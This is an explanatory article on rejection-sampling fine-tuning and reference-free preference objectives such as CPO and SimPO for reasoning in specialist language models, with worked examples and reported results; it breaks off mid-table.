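# Rejection sampling and reference-free preference optimisation as a last training stage for reasoning in specialist language models

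## How a specialist language model is trained, and what its last stage is for

A specialist language model is a general-purpose language model that developers have trained further for one field, such as medicine, chemistry or finance. This further training has several stages. In the last stage, many developers have the model answer a large number of questions whose correct answers they already have, check its answers, and train it again on the results. Some train it only on the correct answers, while others also use the incorrect ones as examples of what the model should make less likely. Researchers disagree about what this last stage achieves, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what a language model computes and how the earlier stages have changed it.

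### Probabilities and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model is given the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. To generate text, a program randomly draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. The same method answers questions, with the question as the opening text and the tokens that follow as the answer. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens are drawn.

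The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Long answers have absurdly small probabilities. A reasoning trace (the written steps a model produces before its final answer) of 3,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁵, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

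$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y the answer, y_t its t-th token and y_{<t} the tokens before that one. The result is the log-probability of the answer, which is zero if the answer is certain and more negative the less likely it is. The 3,000-token trace has a log-probability of about −1,070, or −0.36 per token. The training objectives in dispute differ in whether they use the sum or the average per token, which matters because only the sum counts against long answers.

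In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply a question with an answer and adjust the model to minimise the negative of the sum above. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard likelihood objective. Training makes each token of the supplied answer more probable at its position. Other tokens become less probable only because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, and the objective does not single out any particular wrong answer.

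### From general model to specialist

A specialist language model usually starts as a model that has learned to predict the next token across a vast body of general text. Continued pretraining applies the same objective to texts from the field, such as textbooks, guidelines and research papers. The model gains vocabulary and facts at this stage, but it still only continues documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on questions and commands paired with suitable responses, so that it learns to answer requests.

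The third step is SFT on reasoning traces, which are scarce in specialist fields. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* that field datasets typically contain questions and answers without the reasoning between them, because expert reasoning is difficult to obtain and verify. Paying people to write the reasoning is prohibitively expensive, according to Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*. Developers therefore often have a stronger model write the traces and train the smaller one to reproduce them, a practice known as distillation. The loss in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) covers both the trace and the answer, so that the smaller model learns the steps as well as the conclusion.

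*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of this step on models trained to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The researchers gave Kimi K3, a large open model, 40,000 reactions with their recorded products and had it explain each one. They then trained a student model with 8 billion parameters on these explanations, which raised the share of test products it predicted correctly from 1.2% to 31.0%. One explanation printed in the paper names the wrong nitrogen atom as the one that reacts, and it stayed in the training data.

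The last stage needs correct answers that the model itself has produced, so it becomes possible only after distillation. Before distillation, the model was 1.2% accurate and produced very few correct answers. Afterwards, it found at least one correct product in eight attempts for 51.8% of the training reactions.

Not every developer follows this order. In *Citrus*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took a medical model through all four steps, using hundreds of billions of tokens in the first and about 50,000 pairs of answers in the last, whereas Aneesh and colleagues skipped continued pretraining. Training on checked answers does not always come last. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for physical-world agents, it comes between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

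### One question, eight answers, two routes

The last stage centres on rejection sampling, which means drawing several answers from a model and keeping those that pass a check. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the name comes from statistics. A statistician who cannot sample from a complicated distribution samples from a simpler one and discards the draws that fail a test. For a language model, the simpler distribution is that of the answers it currently produces, and the complicated one is that of good answers.

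Suppose a question describes a man of 62 who wakes with a hot, swollen big toe a month after starting a new tablet for high blood pressure. Fluid from the joint contains the needle-shaped crystals typical of gout. The question asks which drug is the most likely cause, and the options are amlodipine, losartan, hydrochlorothiazide and doxazosin. The answer key lists hydrochlorothiazide, which makes the kidneys retain uric acid. The developers sample eight reasoning traces from the model. Three end in hydrochlorothiazide, two in losartan, two in amlodipine and one in doxazosin. Of the three with the correct answer, two give the right mechanism and one gives a false one, that the drug itself crystallises in the joint. One of the losartan traces diagnoses gout and reasons correctly about uric acid, but gets the direction of losartan's effect on it wrong.

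The first use of rejection sampling is to filter answers. The developers discard the five wrong answers and run SFT on the three correct ones, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). This makes all three traces more probable, including the one with the false mechanism, because the check covered only the final answer. The developers also discard the almost-right losartan trace along with the hopeless ones. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), a paper on a model that detects sarcasm, raises both concerns, that discarded answers may hold useful supervision and that a correct prediction does not guarantee sound reasoning.

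The same eight answers can instead supply preference pairs. Each pair contains a chosen and a rejected answer to the same question, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. Three correct and five wrong answers allow fifteen pairs. A developer who wants a hard contrast might pair a sound hydrochlorothiazide trace with the losartan trace that went wrong at the last step. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a reference model, a frozen copy used to measure how far the trained copy has moved. CPO and SimPO, which are later objectives, do not need the frozen copy.

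Aneesh and colleagues used both methods, one after the other. They drew eight answers per reaction and kept every correct answer of at most 1,024 tokens. This gave them 47,492 examples for SFT, covering 19,668 of the 40,000 reactions. They then drew sixteen answers per reaction from the model trained on these examples. When a reaction's answers included both correct and incorrect products, they paired a random correct trace with the incorrect one whose molecule most resembled the recorded product, which gave 28,747 pairs.

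These counts depend on how good the model already is. Questions it gets wrong every time contribute to neither route, while questions it gets right every time yield many SFT examples but no pairs. A naive filter therefore tilts the SFT data towards what the model finds easy. When Aneesh and colleagues repeated the procedure with a stronger student of 27 billion parameters, the distilled model solved 65.5% of the training reactions in all eight attempts. They kept only one or two answers to each of those reactions, and later found pairs for only 12,079 reactions in total.

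### Checking the answers

Both routes depend on a verifier, a rule or program that checks whether a final answer is correct. Some fields have much better verifiers than others.

Multiple-choice exam questions are easy to check, because a program can compare the chosen option with the answer key using very little compute. But a random guess among four options is correct one time in four, and the reasoning trace that led to the guess then enters the training data as a success.

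A molecule is much harder to guess. Chemists write molecules as text strings in SMILES notation, and since one molecule can have several valid strings, Aneesh and colleagues converted every prediction and every recorded product to a standard form before requiring an exact match. Ignoring the spatial arrangement of atoms would have raised their models' scores by roughly two to four points. More troubling, they accepted an answer even if the model had never formally closed its reasoning section. Under a stricter rule, the smaller student's final accuracy falls from 42.8% to 34.9%, and the gain from training on preference pairs shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.4, which is within noise. The recorded products are also an imperfect answer key. Of 457 test reactions in the class that chemists call reductions, 450 omit the reagent that drives the reaction, so a "correct" prediction there partly means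 agreement with the way a patent database records reactions.

Open-ended clinical advice has no answer key. Wang and colleagues observe that definitive answers to real consultations are often hard to find, and two competent doctors may advise the same patient differently. Developers can recast such cases as questions with fixed options, but the training cases are then tidier than real practice. They can also replace the rule that checks answers with another model. Lambert describes rejection sampling with a reward model, which is trained to score answers, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* used a language model to grade each trace for coherence, repetition and grounding in the image. A grading model can catch the false mechanism in the gout example, which a comparison of options cannot. It also makes mistakes of its own, and Ke and colleagues note that even people find the quality of reasoning hard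 to evaluate. Evidence about the last stage therefore comes disproportionately from questions with an answer key, and it may not apply to the advice a patient might want.

### Offline and online training

The eight gout answers are on-policy data, meaning that they come from the model in training or a very recent copy of it. An explanation by a stronger teacher would be off-policy. *Definitions*, the glossary of Lambert's RLHF Book, gives two senses of "on-policy". In the strict sense, the exact current version of the model generates the data. Work on preferences commonly uses a looser sense, which also allows data from a checkpoint from just before the preference training.

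The looser sense matters because most of the methods here are offline. Developers collect the answers, freeze them as a dataset, and train on it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a fully offline method, in which all sampling happens once, before the model is changed, and the rest is plain SFT. The data become outdated as training proceeds. By the second pass through the dataset, the model may have stopped confusing losartan with hydrochlorothiazide and started making some other error that doesn't appear in the eight old answers.

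Online reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model generate new answers as it changes during training. A verifier or reward model scores these answers, and the model learns from them. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of general reasoning models that finish with two such methods after SFT. The drawback is that generating text is slow. For the 27-billion-parameter chemistry model, a single round of sampling answers for the preference pairs took up to about 60 GPU-hours, while the preference training itself took 4.5. Aneesh and colleagues used an intermediate approach in which each stage was offline, but they sampled new answers between stages.

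### Measuring what changed

A model's accuracy on a single attempt can rise because it has acquired new knowledge or because it answers more consistently, and two other measures, pass@k and plurality voting, help to tell these apart. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The gout question counts as solved under pass@8, although only three of the eight answers are correct. Plurality voting takes the most frequent answer among the samples. Here it selects the correct answer, hydrochlorothiazide, with three votes against two, two and one, but it would have failed if four of the five wrong answers had been losartan. Voting can be used in practice because it needs no answer key, whereas pass@k is only a diagnostic.

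After distillation and before any training on its own answers, the smaller chemistry model was right on 28.7% of single attempts. A vote over nine samples was right on 46.1% of reactions, and at least one of the nine was right on 63.8% (pass@9). So the model could sometimes predict many products that it usually got wrong. If later training raises single-attempt accuracy but leaves pass@k unchanged, that suggests the model has become more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer. A rise in pass@k would suggest that it can now answer new ones. These inferences are safer for predicting molecules than for multiple-choice exams, where random guessing among four options would score about 90% on pass@8.

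Transfer is a change in performance on tasks or fields that the training data did not cover, and it can be negative. Tu and colleagues distinguish in-task tests, which share both the field and the form of the training questions, from in-domain and out-of-domain tests. For a model trained on questions like the one about gout, another exam question on drug side effects is in-task, summarising a patient's notes is in-domain, and a geometry problem is out-of-domain. Kumar and colleagues warn that models may generalise less well outside their field as they specialise, so a model that scores higher on medical exams may do worse in other fields.

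### Three views of the last stage

One view is that fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers is enough, and that the three good gout traces contain most of what the model can learn from the eight samples. Advocates of preference training argue that the five wrong answers add a signal that filtering discards, and that objectives such as CPO and SimPO can use it without a reference model. A more skeptical view is that both methods mainly help the model produce answers it could already find more reliably, and add few new ones.

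## The case for training only on the model's own correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) needs only a model that sometimes answers correctly and a verifier that detects when it does. It uses the ordinary SFT loss, so developers need neither a reference model nor a setting for how strongly to lower the probability of wrong answers. RFT moves the model towards its own distribution of answers with the wrong ones removed, and its first update can point in the same direction as an update from the simplest form of reinforcement learning.

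### The procedure

One round of RFT has five steps, and developers can repeat the round with the new model:

1. Draw N reasoning traces per question from the current model, at a temperature high enough for the traces to differ.
2. Run the verifier on each final answer and discard the traces that fail.
3. Remove traces that duplicate one another.
4. Limit the number of traces per question, so that easy questions do not dominate.
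5. Run SFT on what remains.

What counts as a duplicate depends on the field. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) worked with grade-school word problems and kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. They treated 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different, because a model that sees only one solution per problem has little chance to learn that the order doesn't matter. Operations research needs a looser test, since two programs can look different and still express the same formulation of a problem. In *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each program in an optimisation solver, kept those whose solution matched the known answer, and used a language model to remove those that repeated a strategy. Their traces came from a stronger teacher model, but the same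 filter would work on a model's own traces.

Developers must also decide which checkpoint to train in the fifth step. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) went back to the original base model in every round instead of training the model that drew the samples. This gave similar accuracy on the training task and much better results on tasks that the training data did not cover.

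### What the training aims at

Let r(x, y) be 1 if answer y to question x passes the check and 0 if it fails. Let p(x) be the model's success rate on the question, which is the total probability of all its passing answers. The traces that survive the filter are then draws from

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{p(x)}$$

where P_old is the model that produced the samples. This is the model's own distribution conditioned on being correct. Every wrong answer drops to zero, and the probability of every correct answer grows by the same factor, 1/p(x).

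If the eight samples for the gout question reflect the model's true probabilities, sound traces ending in hydrochlorothiazide have a probability of 25%, traces that reach it through the false mechanism 12.5%, and wrong answers 62.5%. Dividing the probabilities of the correct traces by the success rate of 37.5% gives a target of 67% sound traces and 33% traces with the false mechanism. Sound traces are twice as likely as those with the false mechanism both before and after. A correct trace that the model would almost never have produced also remains rare, unless the success rate was tiny.

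SFT on the surviving traces fits the model to this target. Singh and colleagues derive both halves of the procedure from expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a hidden distribution and fitting a model to it. The fitting half minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_y P^*(y \mid x)\log P^*(y \mid x) - \sum_y P^*(y \mid x)\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

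Only the second sum depends on θ, the parameters that training adjusts. That sum, including its minus sign, is the SFT loss averaged over correct answers.

Reinforcement learning starts elsewhere, from the expected reward. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is the model's average accuracy on the training questions. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of accuracy on one question is

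$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. A wrong answer has r = 0 and contributes nothing, while a correct answer contributes the gradient of its log-probability, exactly as it would in SFT. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STaR* that, in their early version of the method, discarding wrong traces is the same as multiplying their gradients by zero.

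The match is exact only for the first update, and only if training continues from the model that drew the samples. After that, RFT keeps training on the same samples, while online reinforcement learning draws new ones. Singh and colleagues regard this as the key difference between the two. They also say it makes their method practical for large models, because sampling and training can run separately.

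The limit on traces per question changes the objective slightly. If developers keep every correct trace, each question counts in proportion to its success rate p(x), and the gradient is that of average accuracy. If they keep exactly one correct trace from each question that has any, they divide the question's contribution by p(x), which gives ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. Equal proportional improvements then count equally, so raising a success rate from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising one from 40% to 80%. This is arguably the better objective for a developer who wants progress on hard questions.

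Most online methods also give wrong answers a negative weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, subtracts the average reward of all the answers to a question from each answer's reward. Researchers disagree about whether this works better than RAFT++, an online method that learns only from correct answers.

### How many questions yield a correct answer

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and its attempts are independent, N attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1−(1−p)^N. They include both a correct and an incorrect answer, which a preference pair requires, with probability 1−p^N−(1−p)^N.

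| Success rate p | Average correct traces, N = 8 | At least one correct, N = 8 | At least one correct, N = 20 | Both kinds, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 57% | 88% | 57% |
| 50% | 4 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 7.2 | over 99% | over 99% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.9 | over 99% | over 99% | 8% |

A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time supplies nine times as many traces as one it answers correctly 10% of the time. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of questions at 90%, 50% and 10%. With eight samples per question and no limit on how many traces are kept, the easy third supplies 60% of the traces and the hard third under 7%. A limit of two traces per question raises the hard third's share to 16%. Drawing more samples also helps, but at a success rate of 1%, four in five questions still have no correct trace after twenty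 samples.

Questions in real sets vary more in difficulty than an average accuracy shows. If every reaction had been equally hard for the distilled chemistry student model of Aneesh and colleagues, its single-attempt accuracy of 28.7% would have given a pass@9 of 95%. The measured pass@9 was 63.8%, so the model must have had almost no chance on a large share of the reactions.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, measured how coverage falls as questions get harder. Their models recommend short videos. Each model sees a user's history and a list of candidates, all as short codes without titles or captions, then writes a rationale and ranks ten of the candidates. Exactly one candidate is a video the user liked, shared, followed from or watched at length, and a trace passes only if it ranks that video first. The researchers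 drew eight traces per prompt from each of two models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 6,000 prompts and kept the first that passed. Both models covered about 32% of the prompts. The last column below shows the coverage that eight independent random rankings would achieve.

| Candidates in the list | Coverage, 1.7B model | Coverage, 8B model | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 54% | 57% |
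| 20 | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 24% |
| 50 | 23% | 23% | 15% |
| 100 | 13% | 14% | 8% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because a model that repeats itself covers fewer prompts than a random ranker with the same accuracy. Even so, many of the accepted traces, especially for short lists, probably passed by luck. RFT did not help. The researchers scored rankings from 0 to 1 according to how high the right video came in the top five. After RFT, the 1.7B model's score went from 0.225 to 0.223, and the 8B model's fell from 0.237 to 0.211, a drop larger than the statistical uncertainty. Reinforcement learning with the same check, which gave credit only when the right video came first, did not improve either model significantly, whereas a reward with partial credit for near misses raised the 8B model to 0.277. This suggests that the check caused much of the problem.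 The test had only 400 users, but it suggests that RFT can make a model worse when its filter accepts too many lucky answers.

### From STaR to ReST-EM

The loop dates from 2022, when Zelikman and colleagues applied it to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They showed the model a few worked examples and had it write one trace per question, always choosing the most likely next token. They fine-tuned the original model on the traces that reached the correct answer, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples alone to 68.8%. The same model trained to give answers without any reasoning reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1%, and the final model had trained on only a quarter of the questions.

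For questions the model kept failing, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for a trace leading to it, and deleted the hint from the training data. This raised CommonsenseQA accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger, but it raised GSM8K accuracy to only 10.7%. When Singh and colleagues tried such hints a year later, they found many more traces with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, so they left the hints out.

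Yuan and colleagues gave RFT its name. They first trained LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then drew 100 traces per question from each model. They removed traces with wrong answers or wrong calculations, added the distinct ones to the human solutions, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the combined set. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion one, but barely changed for the 33-billion one, going from 54.6% to 54.5%. The largest model had overfitted the training questions, so its 100 traces per question included an average of 88.7 correct ones but only 2.78 distinct solutions, compared with more than five for the smaller models.

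The variety of solutions seems to have mattered more than their number. Training with all the duplicates took much longer than training without them and gave about the same accuracy. Pooling traces from several models, which yielded roughly 13 distinct solutions per question, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%. This is not strictly training a model on its own correct answers, but it was the best version of the method tested.

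Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, repeats the loop for several rounds. They applied it to PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Models trained on their own verified solutions gained much more than models trained on human-written ones. The gains also grew with model size, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues had seen on easier problems. The improvement tailed off after a couple of rounds, which Singh and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting on a small set of problems. Accuracy under majority voting also rose, as did pass@k, which is evidence against the view that the method only makes a model repeat its known answers more reliably.

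### Collecting what several specialists have found

By 2026 some developers were using RFT to consolidate the results of reinforcement learning. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), by the OneRec Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a model that recommends short videos, products, advertisements and live streams. Reinforcement learning on all four areas at once generally gave weaker results than on each alone, apparently because the areas required conflicting changes to the model. The team therefore used GRPO to train a specialist for each area and sampled reasoning traces from each specialist. They kept the traces that led to an item the user had chosen and removed those that were low-quality or inconsistent. They then fine-tuned a single model on the remaining traces from all four specialists, starting from the model that had learned all four areas together.

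The merged data helped most when the model could make many suggestions. Recall@64, the share of the user's chosen items that appear among 64 suggestions, rose from 5.86% to 7.50% for advertisements and from 16.03% to 18.35% for live streams. The separate specialists scored 7.39% and 18.62%, so one model did roughly as well as two specialists in their own areas. With a single suggestion, the scores barely rose, from 1.32% to 1.34% for advertisements and from 2.46% to 2.53% for live streams. The team attributes this to reinforcement learning concentrating a model on a few confident choices, and says that fine-tuning on a broad set of successful traces restores some of the range. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of filtering from that of having four specialist teachers. On-policy distillation, in which the specialists score the student's own traces token by token, gave comparable results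 overall.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* has a similar design with a single teacher. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the developers used the resulting model only to generate traces. They chose not to train it further because they found that its traces mixed correct with spurious reasoning and covered a narrow range. They sampled four traces per question, kept about a million after filtering, and restarted training from the pretrained checkpoint on these traces and ordinary question-answer data. They judged one cycle to be enough. The published benchmark scores are for the final model, after a second round of reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much the RFT step contributed.

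In both systems, reinforcement learning explores possible solutions, and RFT turns the successful ones into a dataset that developers can inspect, filter and reuse to train another model. This may be the strongest practical argument for RFT, because traces that passed a good check remain useful after the model that generated them is obsolete.

### Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

The main objection to RFT is that checking the final answer does not test the steps before it. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples of this from CommonsenseQA. A typical trace contains a claim that the answer must have a certain property and an unexplained claim that one of the options has it. That option is correct, so the trace still enters the training data.

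The filter improves reasoning on average, because bad reasoning leads to a wrong answer more often than sound reasoning does. In the gout example, two of the eight sampled traces are sound, compared with two of the three that pass. But further rounds would not remove the flawed trace that passes. If the model learned its target perfectly, all its answers to that question would be correct, so the verifier would reject none of them, but a third would still give the false mechanism.

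The harm from accepting lucky guesses depends on how easily a guess can pass. Suppose a model reasons its way to the correct option in a share s of its attempts at a four-option question, and guesses blindly in the rest. Of all its attempts, a share s is then accepted through reasoning and (1−s)/4 through guessing. Guesses make up 3% of the accepted traces at s = 0.9, but 69% at s = 0.1. The accepted traces therefore contain the worst reasoning on hard questions, which developers most want to keep because they are hard and rare in the data. Balancing by difficulty makes this problem worse on multiple-choice exams, but does little harm where a lucky guess is almost impossible, as when the model must write out a molecule.

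Sampling at higher temperatures carries a related risk. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to find correct answers to more questions, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In their arithmetic experiments, the written steps became meaningless. Yet Yuan and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and gained five or six points with most of their models. Those models had already learned from human solutions, and Yuan and colleagues checked the calculations as well as the answer, which may explain the difference.

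Developers have added several filters. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* used a critic model to grade each trace and favoured questions on which the four samples agreed. On specialist knowledge, a critic may share the misconception it is supposed to detect. If it shares the misconception that the blood-pressure drug crystallises in the joint, it will approve the faulty gout trace. Agreement among samples guards against lucky guesses, but four traces can reach the same answer through the same faulty reasoning. Selecting for agreement also favours easy questions. If a developer required all four samples to be correct, a question with a 90% success rate would qualify 66% of the time and one with a 50% rate only 6% of the time.

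Another test is whether the reasoning helps the model at all. The *OneReason Technical Report* compared the log-probability of the correct item with and without the preceding trace. The traces lowered it on average in all four areas when the model had only had SFT, but raised it in all four after RFT. Some of that change may come from the reinforcement learning between the two stages. A trace can also make the right item more likely and still be false. Tang and colleagues trained their best recommender with a reward on the final ranking alone. They then had another language model compare its rationales with those of Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model that could read the video captions. The two ranked about equally well, but the recommender lost 66 of the 100 comparisons on the accuracy of statements about individual videos and won none. In one case it justified its first choice as a summary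 of a novel that appeared nowhere in the candidates or the history. This recommender is an extreme case because it had only seen codes, but it shows that a model rewarded only for its answers can rank well and still give false explanations.

In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) scored the steps without human labels. They stopped a trace partway, had the model complete it several times, and counted how many completions reached the correct answer. They then trained a second model to predict these counts and used its predictions to score whole traces. This method favours steps that tend to lead to the right answer, so a false step from which the model usually recovers still scores well.

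The step scores made little difference as an extra filter for RFT. On LogiQA-v2, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 45.5% after SFT, 47.8% after RFT with the answer check alone, and between 47.9% and 48.1% with step scores added. On ReClor, a second logic test that the training data did not cover, keeping only the best-scored traces raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.2%, but keeping more traces per question reduced that advantage to 0.3 points. DPO, which paired the model's correct solutions with its incorrect ones, reached 53.1% on LogiQA-v2 without step scores.

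## The case for also training on wrong answers, without a reference model

Supporters of preference training point out that SFT does not train against any particular wrong answer, and that wrong traces often share much of their text with correct ones. Training on the sound gout traces may therefore also raise the probability of the losartan trace that went wrong only near the end. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed this effect on grade-school mathematics in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. When they fine-tuned a model only on its correct solutions, the log-probability of its incorrect solutions also rose and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

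Training on preference pairs addresses this problem directly, because the same update can raise the probability of the correct answer and lower that of the incorrect one. Supporters of CPO and SimPO also claim that this works as well or better without a reference model. The two claims need separate evidence. The main early experiment on reasoning kept the reference model, while the experiments that dropped it tested translation and chat.

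### From comparing answers to DPO

All the losses in this family build on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into the probability that one competitor beats another. If a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to question x have rewards r, the model gives

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding or subtracting the same amount from both leaves it unchanged, which causes a problem later.

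In the older form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fitted a separate reward model to people's comparisons of answers. They then trained the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where P_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The distribution that maximises this objective has a known form:

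$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and since both answers in a pair belong to the same question, Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the model in training in place of P*, and taking the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, gives the DPO loss:

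$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The reward of an answer is now β times the change in its log-probability since training began. At the start nothing has changed, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Each update then pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength, and this push weakens as the gap between their rewards grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weakening could cause the model to degenerate.

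For questions with an answer key, the theory behind DPO implies almost the same ideal outcome as RFT. If correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the formula for P* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^{1/β}, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The success rate on the gout question would rise from 37.5% to over 99.99%, and the correct traces would keep their relative probabilities, as they do under RFT. The two camps disagree mainly about how close a limited amount of training on a few samples can get to that outcome.

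### What the reference model costs and protects

The reference model takes extra memory and time, because a second copy of the model has to process every answer. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) say in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* that DPO needs twice the memory and twice the computation per token in the forward pass. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured a smaller saving on eight GPUs, where dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. They also point out that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if developers run the reference model separately from training. These savings alone are therefore a fairly weak reason to drop the reference model.

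According to Rafailov and colleagues, staying near the reference model keeps the model's answers among the kinds that the reward model can judge accurately. It also preserves variety, so that the model does not collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Accuracy is much less of a concern when a verifier compares a molecule or a number with an answer key, since the key stays just as accurate however far the model moves. Variety still matters, because pass@k depends on it.

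DPO also does less to keep the trained model close to the reference model than its formula suggests. People who compare answers sometimes disagree, and their disagreement limits how large a reward gap fits the data. A verifier always ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, so the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, however far the model moves from the reference.

### CPO and the translation problem

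Xu and colleagues developed CPO for machine translation, starting from ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on human translations. When they scored translations into English with two automatic quality models, ALMA's output scored higher than the human version for 73% of sentences on one and 60% on the other, so imitating the human translations more closely would not help much. ALMA's remaining faults were small, such as leaving out part of a sentence, and SFT could not single them out.

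The researchers therefore collected three translations of each sentence, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. The two quality models scored all three. The researchers used the highest-scoring translation as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and left out the third. Many of the rejected translations were still good.

CPO's preference term comes from DPO by assuming a uniform reference model, one that gives every answer the same probability. The two reference terms then cancel:

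$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

"Uniform" here must mean uniform over whole answers, whatever their length. A model that gave every next token the same probability would make long answers far less likely than short ones, so the terms would not cancel.

Xu and colleagues justify dropping the reference model by proving that the CPO loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal model that already matches the preferred data. The proof makes the strong assumption that the ideal model gives the chosen answer a probability of 1. No model can do this for each of three correct traces to the same question. The assumption gives the rejected answer a probability of 0, and the proof uses the logarithm of that probability, which is undefined. Ordinary DPO also uses the SFT model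 as its reference, not an ideal one. The theorem is therefore better read as motivation for CPO than as proof that CPO approximates DPO as people use it.

The preference term alone does not anchor the model to anything, so CPO adds a constraint that the model must stay close to the distribution of chosen answers. Under the same assumption about the ideal model, the constraint reduces to the SFT loss on the chosen answer, which is the likelihood term:

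$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}} - \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The table gives average scores from one of the quality models for five versions of ALMA.

| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
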